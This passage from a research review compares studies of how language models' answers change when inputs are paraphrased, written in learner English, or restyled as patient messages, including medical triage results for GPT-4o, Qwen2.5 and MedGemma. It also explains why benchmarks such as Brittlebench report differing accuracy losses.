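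The *content* scale makes this study harder to read as a test of rewording, because it measures how relevant and well developed the ideas are, and a request at a low level may ask for less. The judge model compared each reply with a good translation of the original request, which could penalize a chatbot for missing something the user never wrote. People gave 100 of the translations an average rating of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. The judge's scores for replies had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings, and the study covers only the first reply in a conversation.

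Patients' messages are a more serious case because the reply may affect whether someone sees a doctor. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or style of language changed. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested this with five models and ten physicians. GPT-4o rewrote patient descriptions to sound more colourful or more uncertain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. The models and physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

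GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, slightly more often than individual physicians did. A more colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 15.9. The score of MedGemma 27B, a model built for medicine, was lower on the original descriptions but never fell by more than 3.6 points.

Colourful language may also make symptoms sound more serious, so different advice could be correct. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, and Qwen2.5 32B lost 13.0. The physicians gained 0.8, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had selected cases in which the physicians' advice was stable. The models' losses are still good evidence of over-sensitivity.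 The study did not test spelling or grammar mistakes.

### Why the figures differ

The studies appear to conflict over paraphrases mostly because they score models differently. Brittlebench reports almost no loss in average accuracy for seven of its eight models, while Faghih and colleagues describe widespread instability on individual questions. Their averages mostly agree. The answer format may add to the difference, because a model choosing from four options has fewer ways to change its answer than one writing freely.

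Claude and GPT-5 received the same paraphrases in Brittlebench, so neither the generator nor the validity check can explain why only GPT-5 lost accuracy. The cause must be the model, its settings or a problem with the runs. Results from Hallucination-R1 are another reason to be cautious about GPT-5's drop. Hallucination-R1 used a paraphraser that searched for wordings that cause errors, and GPT-5 then failed on 6.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly. In Brittlebench, unrestricted paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by 4.55 points from 73.97, which is also a loss of 6.2% of its correct answers. The questions and settings differed, but ordinary paraphrases would normally cause fewer errors than ones chosen to cause them.

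Results for learner English depend most on the validity check. The 20-point losses come from a chain of automatic rewrites with a fairly unreliable check, while the small losses come from short instructions that people edited by hand. Results also depend on which part of the message changes. An error in "translate this text" leaves the text to be translated intact, but a missing word in a maths problem can remove the one relation needed to solve it.

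It is less clear how much the source of the paraphrases matters. In Niu and Bansal's test, paraphrases from a network trained on ParaNMT hurt VHRED's performance about three times as much as PPDB replacements did, probably in part because they lost more content. None of the studies of large language models described here compares PPDB, a ParaNMT-trained model and a prompted language model in the same test. Romanou and colleagues come closest by asking GPT-4o for three kinds of paraphrase: new words, new structure and free rewording. The kind of paraphrase made little difference to average accuracy, with each model's three results within about 1.5 points of each other. Because these paraphrases all came from a single careful generator, it remains open whether a less careful one would change the results beyond the effect of its invalid paraphrases.
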